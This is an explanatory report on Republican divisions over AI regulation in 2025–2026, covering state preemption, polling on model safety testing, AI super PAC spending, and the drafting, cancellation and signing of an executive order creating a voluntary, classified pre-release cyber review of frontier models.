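Republicans argued most openly over federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a ten-year moratorium on those laws to Trump's tax bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped defeat it, saying that Congress should not stop states from protecting "Tennessee creators and precious children" until it passed its own protections. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July, hours before passing the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

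The idea came back within months, when the White House considered an executive order against state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote, "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI," according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bannon devoted a long segment of *War Room* to the order in early December. He hoped to repeat the campaign that had helped defeat the moratorium, according to a report in The Verge that AlterNet quotes. But in the summer his allies had needed to persuade senators, many of whom had to answer to state officials. This time the decision was Trump's alone, and he signed the order.

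State Republicans then had to decide whether to defy Trump. The White House told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required AI companies to be more open about safety. Fiefia complained that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he kept criticising the AI industry's political money during his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June. In Florida, DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" failed.

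Conservative organisations split in much the same way over the March 2026 framework, in which the White House asked Congress for a single national law. Americans for Prosperity, Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform and the technology trade association NetChoice signed a letter supporting the framework. So did Nathan Leamer, the critic of Kremer who works for the AI industry's political network. The signatories said differing state laws would discourage investment and help China, but accepted that states should enforce their own laws against fraud and harm to children.

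Social conservatives set up a rival coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, just after the White House released the framework. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies, where one of the May letter's signers works. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections.

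Each camp supports whichever level of government is more likely to give it the rules it wants, rather than holding a consistent view of federal power. Accelerationists want the federal government to override the states but regulate little itself. Populists defend the states' right to make AI law, and the signers of the May letter also wanted a federal veto over new models.

Trump's voters are not firmly on either side of the preemption fight. In Politico's poll, 59% said the federal government should set the rules for AI, as the White House wants, and 24% preferred the states. But the AI Policy Institute found that only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI altogether, so some may want a national law without wanting states to wait for one.

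### What Republican voters want

Most Republicans support government oversight of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| 2026 poll | People asked | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, May | Republican voters | The government tests models for safety before release | 79% |
| Future of Life Institute, May | Republican voters | The government can block models that threaten national security | 87% |
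| ARI, May | 750 Republican voters | The law requires independent security tests of the most advanced systems | 71% |
| ARI, May | 750 Republican voters | The government can delay a model that experts consider a serious cyber or biological threat | 81% |
| Politico, May | Trump's 2024 voters | The government imposes strict rules or sets broad principles | About 75% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Republicans among registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | 61% |
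| Navigator, October | Republicans in a national survey | More regulation of AI | 61% |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for AI regulation and employs one of the signers, released its poll on 22 May, four days after the public learned of the letter. Kahn's article, which reported the results, gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact questions, so the two percentages deserve less weight than the others. The 87% support for blocking dangerous models also does not measure support for the letter, because the poll's proposal assumes that a model threatens national security, and few people would want such a model released. The letter's approval rule would delay the release of every potentially dangerous frontier model, including those that turned out to be harmless.

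ARI published its full questions, which show how a sponsor's choices affect the answers. One question asked Republicans to choose between two slogans from Trump's circle, Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Bessent's won by 71% to 12%, but a slogan that promises safety is hard to reject.

Another ARI question was closer to the letter's demand. Half of the respondents wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines, 41% said the government must approve AI systems as safe before release, and 9% chose neither. But the question did not include voluntary testing as an option. When a different question in the same survey did, 17% chose it and 12% wanted no testing standards at all. The combined 91% therefore overstates support for government review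 or approval, and the 71% for testing required by law is a better guide.

The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters from all parties about federal oversight in eight ways to measure the effect of wording. Support ranged from 78%, when the alternative was no regulation, to 59%, for testing the most capable models for national security risks. The question about testing was the closest of the eight to the letter's subject, although it concerned testing rather than approval. The institute introduced that question by explaining that government experts were already testing models before release.

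Polls without a sponsor in the AI debate also find majorities for regulation. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats favored more regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the left-leaning pollster Navigator Research, also found 61% support among Republicans. That is lower than in FLI's and ARI's polls, but "more regulation" is also vaguer than testing dangerous models, so sponsorship alone may not explain the gap. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Unlike many questions about regulation, this one mentioned a drawback, though not the possibility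 that China would benefit.

Pollsters rarely present the case against regulation before asking people's views. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about government tests for AI that makes decisions in areas such as healthcare and hiring, and gave them arguments for and against. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, but the researchers concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

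Republicans have become less worried than Democrats about AI in general. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found almost no difference, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Transformer). Only 11% of Republicans were more excited than concerned (Mahoning Matters). But in May 2026, 44% of Republicans told the Harris Poll that their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios, 2026). By September, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The survey questions differed, so the results do not measure a trend precisely, but they suggest that the parties have moved apart on how dangerous AI is while majorities of both still want rules.

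AI is not a priority for most voters. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, the fastest growth of any issue in the survey, which put it level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation and 44% chose jobs and the economy. A Republican who ignores the majority who support AI testing may lose few votes, which helps explain how the White House could resist a demand that polled so well.

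The risk to the party is growing, though. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI, although Fox News found voters closely divided on which party would handle it better. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos in October that Trump's administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 43% wanted limits on building data centres, according to a Taiwanese report on the poll. That 43% is well short of the Republican supermajority against data centres described in *Blaming China won't save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

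### Campaign money

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national law, is the accelerationists' main tool in elections. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, a figure that includes all its affiliated groups. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million in June. Leading the Future had $31 million in hand in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and just over $20 million after the November elections.

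Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. In February, the company announced $20 million for Public First Action, a related nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Public First is an awkward ally for Humans First, whose launch pledge asked politicians to refuse money from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Conservatives who want strict rules but distrust every AI company have no election fund of comparable size.

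AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

Advertising in Republican races often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but his voters were not asked to choose between the two camps on AI.

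Both networks spent much less on the general election, and Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. Sledge's sources thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Spending on a safe seat can also earn the goodwill of someone who is almost certain to vote on AI bills. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

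Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, so the results show little about which position on AI helps a Republican. Voters were clearer about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

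## How the White House considered approval and dropped it

For a few days in early May 2026, before Humans First wrote to Trump, the White House seemed to be considering an approval rule. Aides began disowning the idea within hours of a senior official describing it on television. They drafted a voluntary review instead, but Trump called it off a few hours before he was due to sign it.

### The first reports and the retreat

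On Monday 4 May the New York Times reported that Trump might give the government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a working group of officials and technology executives would design the process, and that a formal government review was one option. White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before. Approval was in dispute from the start, as some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

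Politico reported on Tuesday that companies might have to go through the government before releasing a model. On Wednesday 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, gave the clearest on-the-record endorsement of the idea. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

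Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that evening on X, where she had opened an official account the week before. Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reports that she wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". She also said it would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy", to deploy the technology safely, but she did not mention Hassett or approval.

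The explicit denial came on Thursday from an anonymous official. Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) quotes the official as saying that Hassett's remarks were "taken out of context a little bit", that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, and that only "one or two people" were intent on regulation. Hassett's full sentence describes a process that ends in release after proof of safety, so the context does little to soften his remarks. In the same article, Daniel Castro, president of a think tank funded partly by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, said the industry was alarmed because a company could lose much of its market if officials held back its model for weeks or months while approving a competitor's.

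White House officials continued to disagree after the denial. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, reported on 7 May that aides had worked on several draft orders. Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, similar to what Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed four days later. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026) reported that by Friday a senior technology lobbyist was complaining that "there is no clarity".

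### The contest over who would test

Agencies were meanwhile fighting over who would examine the models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person calling the dispute a "knife fight". The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. The Commerce Department already had CAISI and wanted to keep the work.

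On Friday 8 May, CAISI took down a web page it had posted three days earlier to announce its latest testing agreements. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) repeats the Washington Post's explanation that the White House was sensitive about the announcement.

The intelligence agencies had a strong case for testing models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, was already testing Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), while CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the agencies early access. But one official told Politico that part of the aim was to let the agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China knew their capabilities. An agency that wants to use software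 flaws against foreign governments has some reason to keep the ones it finds secret, which would conflict with any duty to get them fixed.

Commerce officials argued that testing by intelligence agencies would discourage companies from cooperating and make other countries see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The first fear may be exaggerated, because one person told Politico that industry officials had themselves asked for the intelligence agencies to lead. Uren wanted those agencies involved but not in charge, because chemical and biological weapons are not the NSA's speciality.

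### The draft order

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the order Trump was due to sign. The draft largely settled the contest in favour of the NSA. Officials would have 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, would be consulted, but the draft did not mention CAISI. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting requirements on companies, which does not match the text Gizmodo printed.

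A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualified. If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 90 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The two sides would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to secure critical infrastructure. The draft counts the 90 days back from release to these partners, not from public release as press accounts generally do, so ordinary customers might have waited longer. The leaked text made 90 days the maximum, although Axios had described the period as "at least" 90 days.

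The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse, set up within 30 days, where AI companies and infrastructure operators could work with the government to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry because other agencies usually do this work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that it reflected the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in April Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, had called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

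Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that David Sacks and Ryan Baasch pushed for this language. Baasch was Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council.

The draft therefore met neither of the letter's main demands, because testing was voluntary and the government could not withhold approval. The benchmark measured only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not have qualified for review. On 20 May The Daily Signal reported that the order would put off deciding what to do if the review found a model dangerous.

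### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Trump said on camera that he postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he did not specify, and because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he added that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker".

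Accounts of what changed Trump's mind come almost entirely from anonymous sources. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still advised the White House from outside. Officials briefed him on the draft that week, and he told them he could live with it, though he wanted a shorter review period. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that he began objecting on Wednesday night, then called Trump on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff. A senior White House official said Sacks "derailed it". Sacks did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

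The evidence that Sacks caused the cancellation is much better than the evidence that Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg did. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says Trump spoke with all three between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), says that warnings from all three helped persuade Trump, but places his calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon. By then he had already told reporters that he was postponing the order. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Musk wrote on X that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, though both men had reason to play down their influence.

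Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not come at such short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send less senior people. These scheduling problems might explain a new date, but not Trump's complaint about the text. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that the industry also found sympathetic officials on the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs.

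According to anonymous officials, Sacks's main objection was that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, with companies waiting for approval before every release. He also warned that reviews would slow American companies and help China. The Post's sources add that he thought the order could delay small updates to existing models and that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who drafted the order answered that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a future administration.

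Sacks had made a related argument on his podcast earlier that month. He accepted that concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. His point about the companies was true of Anthropic, but the signers of the Humans First letter were unwilling to rely on every other developer to do the same.

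Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most capable models, had by contrast indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. The public evidence for this was weaker at the time. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", which is much vaguer than endorsing a 90-day review. Other companies had pushed to cut the period to 14 days. Anyone who shares Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture could see the two companies' support as a reason to distrust the draft, though few of their smaller competitors were likely to have a model that reached the NSA's threshold.

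### Whether the letter made a difference

The letter came too late to have prompted the White House to consider approval, and it did not revive the idea. The signers sent it on Friday 15 May, nine days after Wiles's post and eight days after the anonymous official played down regulation. When Axios reported the letter on Monday 18 May, it said that even officials who supported testing had already backed away from approval. By Tuesday officials were giving the industry a summary of the order, and by Wednesday the press was describing a voluntary framework, which Trump shelved on Thursday.

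The letter might still have had a smaller influence. The Daily Signal reported that officials had earlier considered a draft requiring companies to give the government early access, but it did not say when they dropped that version. If they dropped it after 15 May, they were moving away from what the signers wanted. Some people were still pressing for mandatory testing in the final negotiations before Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A letter from loyal supporters would have helped them, but no one has reported that they used it.

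None of the main accounts of the negotiations, from Politico, the Washington Post, Axios, Semafor and WIRED, links the letter to a change in the order's text. Reporters attribute the changes they can trace, such as the clause against licensing and the later cut in the review period, to Sacks, Baasch and the industry. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the order, and says executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the White House it could not put the matter off forever.

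Bannon and the other signers had asked Trump for an order requiring government approval of frontier AI models. The draft he rejected on 21 May expressly did not authorise such a requirement, though Gizmodo made it sound like their proposal by writing that they had urged him "to sign the executive order". The rejection was still bad news for them, because it showed that Trump would hesitate over far less than they had requested.

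### Whether a voluntary review would stay voluntary

Writing for the legal publication Lawfare five days after the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein objected to both the decision and the way Trump had made it. They argued that the draft was about as mild as a serious response to frontier models could be, and that officials had spent weeks negotiating it but a few calls had stopped it. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw no reliable process in the White House for resolving disagreements about AI, and concluded that only Congress could provide stable policy. They also thought opponents of the order were defeating their own purpose, because if a dangerous model caused a major cyberattack, a government without an agreed procedure would write rules in a panic, and those would probably be harsher.

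They nevertheless took Sacks's main worry seriously, accepting that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one and that a company taking part would release its model later than one that did not. The programme in the May draft could have become compulsory in several ways. Some officials already wanted to make review a condition of federal contracts, and a company that depends on those contracts cannot easily refuse. Banks and utilities might also have preferred models that the NSA had examined. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the version Trump later signed as "voluntary in form" but still building "significant institutional architecture".

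The clause against licensing offered only limited protection. It stopped agencies from treating that section of the order as authority for a licensing system, but a later president could have repealed the clause and kept the benchmark, the staff and the procedures. The drafters told Sacks that the order would not bind future administrations, but this supports his concern, because the clause would not bind them either. Still, a president who wanted compulsory review could start one without the May draft, and would need legal authority to enforce it in either case, so stopping the draft would at most have slowed that president down.

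The White House also left an unwritten form of approval in place. Kahn, citing press reports, says it had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. The government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, a comparable model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called this sort of arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

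## Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, twelve days after he called off the first signing, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending computer systems. The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The review of frontier models is in section 3, which is just over a page long.

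### How the review works

Section 3 required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) to design the review by 1 August. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the main developers, does not appear in the text.

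As in the May draft, the departments first had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models will reach the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its result without seeing the test.

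The developer chooses whether to take part. It can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access on terms that protect its trade secrets and limit what the government may do with the model. The two sides then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order has no rule for settling a disagreement about who qualifies as a trusted partner.

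Officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the date when its developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The draft order counted the days back from the same point. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes companies sharing previews of models before releasing them to the public. Suppose a company plans to release a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's 30 days would begin in early September and end two months before the public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the company could instead release the model to everyone on 2 October.

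The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and the first to get the model. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Under the final clause of section 3, which is nearly the same as in the May draft, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also has no procedure for a model that alarms its examiners, who can only warn the developer. Developers have little protection either, because a standard provision at the end of the order prevents anyone from enforcing it in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

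### The letter, the draft and the order compared

In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the order largely similar to the leaked draft, except that the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

| | Letter of 15 May | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take part | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
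| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and defence | Cyber abilities | Cyber abilities |
| Reviewer | The government; the published passages name no agency | The government; the NSA's director decides which models qualify | The government; the NSA's director decides which models qualify |
| Time allowed | Not given in the published passages | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
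| Power to refuse release | Yes | No | No |

The order deals most fully with two of the dangers in the letter, cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, for which the evidence is also strongest. It partly covers financial systems, since a model that could break into a bank would probably do well on a hacking benchmark, though one that could only manipulate prices would not. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who go on to commit fraud. Prosecution may deter some criminals, but it doesn't prevent the release of a model that helps them.

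The order leaves out elections and, like the May draft, biological weapons. It does not limit officials to cyber tests, so if a model qualified because of its hacking ability, they might also test its knowledge of biology, but the developer could refuse. The government's testing for biological dangers therefore still depends on CAISI's separate agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earliest of these agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not require public disclosure of the results.

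Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The memorandum covers the military's own use of AI, but not how an enemy might use an American model.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. On Monday 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On Tuesday officials went through the framework with AI companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep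 AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the details, so even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed (not open-weight) model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office responsible.

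Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, although the phrase could refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would go further than the letter's request by restricting a company's internal use of an unreleased model for up to a month. This would address a real danger, since OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model, but the restriction would apply only to companies that volunteered and only during the review.

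Sources differ on which companies have joined. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part, and Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as reviewing a draft of a process they might choose to join. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. There is therefore better evidence that these companies attended than that any of them committed to submitting a particular model.

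The framework's most serious gap is that it excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Nolan observes that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington, but Alibaba and DeepSeek were never likely to join a voluntary American review. The more practical loss is the chance to examine open models from American companies such as Nvidia. Officials told the industry they might add open models later, according to The Daily Signal.

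The exemption from review could help developers of open models catch up with the leading companies. But some of these developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. The government had no power to approve models.

### Whether a light review is enough

David Sacks, whose objections had helped stop the May draft, praised the order the day Trump signed it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him as calling the 30-day period a "game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". He said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a meaningful jump in cyber abilities, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates such as Anthropic's from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The White House science office added that oversight of every new model would have "chilling effects on free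 speech and innovation". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted what it called Biden's top-down approach with the administration's cooperation with industry.

This case is reasonable if the aim is to give defenders a head start. Officials need early access to a few very capable models to help hospitals, banks and government networks patch their software before attackers exploit it, but they do not need a veto over every release. However, the signers wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer would not hold it back.

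Sacks also promised more than the order provides. The order lets the agencies set the threshold and has no exemption for routine updates. He wrote that it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, but the clause only stops officials from using section 3 as the authority for one. They can still restrict a model under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later when it used export controls against Anthropic.

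His claim about delay is doubtful too. A 30-day review does not delay a release if it runs alongside work the company would be doing anyway. But in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If the developer's employees also have limited access during the review, they cannot do much of that work, and a finished model might have to wait for most of a month.

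CSIS criticised the order for doing too little. Five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the review would mainly extend an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS concluded that accelerationists still dominated White House policy and that the public wanted more regulation than the administration did. It also worried that having officials consult Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, put political judgement above technical expertise. The last criticism is weaker, because officials consult Wiles through the national cyber director and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

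On 9 July, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service listed gaps in the order, which did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new funding and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. The service warned that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for hackers.

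The August framework did little to close these gaps. Its definition is still vague, responsibility is still divided, and its criteria exclude open models. Major developers now seem less likely to refuse, given how many attended the meeting. Thirty days may also be enough for hacking tests, since the UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model, though the institute may have had access earlier. A summer-long biology trial would take longer than that, but the order does not call for one.

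Some critics feared that the review would not be voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that once the White House considers a model a national security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, others will see participation as what a careful company does.

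These criticisms can be reconciled with CSIS's. The order places few demands on developers, but the officials who run the review have other ways to hurt a company that refuses.

### Attempts to make the framework public

Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework concerned national security and was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. At the briefing, officials said they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

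Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the day of the meeting. Their letter, included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. The senators asked what standards officials would use to restrict a model, under what legal authority, who would decide, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could contest a decision. They supported action against dangerous models but argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

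Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of power in the executive branch, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to many federal records. On 1 September it sued four agencies, and its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster handling of the request. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any legal authority. This describes the order poorly, because the order lets a developer ignore the review. It is closer to what officials had done with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June.

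The government's first response was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the response had revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for joining the GOLD EAGLE cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

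On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any records on the review framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. The list of withheld records, which officials had to provide, shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The list also includes a draft executive order from 24 May, so the White House was working on a new version within three days of the cancelled signing.

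Officials cited three FOIA exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The exemption for classified information is surprising because Constantin reported in August that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the document later, or the report may have been wrong. The exemption for privileged material is also open to challenge if the document is the finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also filed a FOIA request, told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one were "textbook public records".

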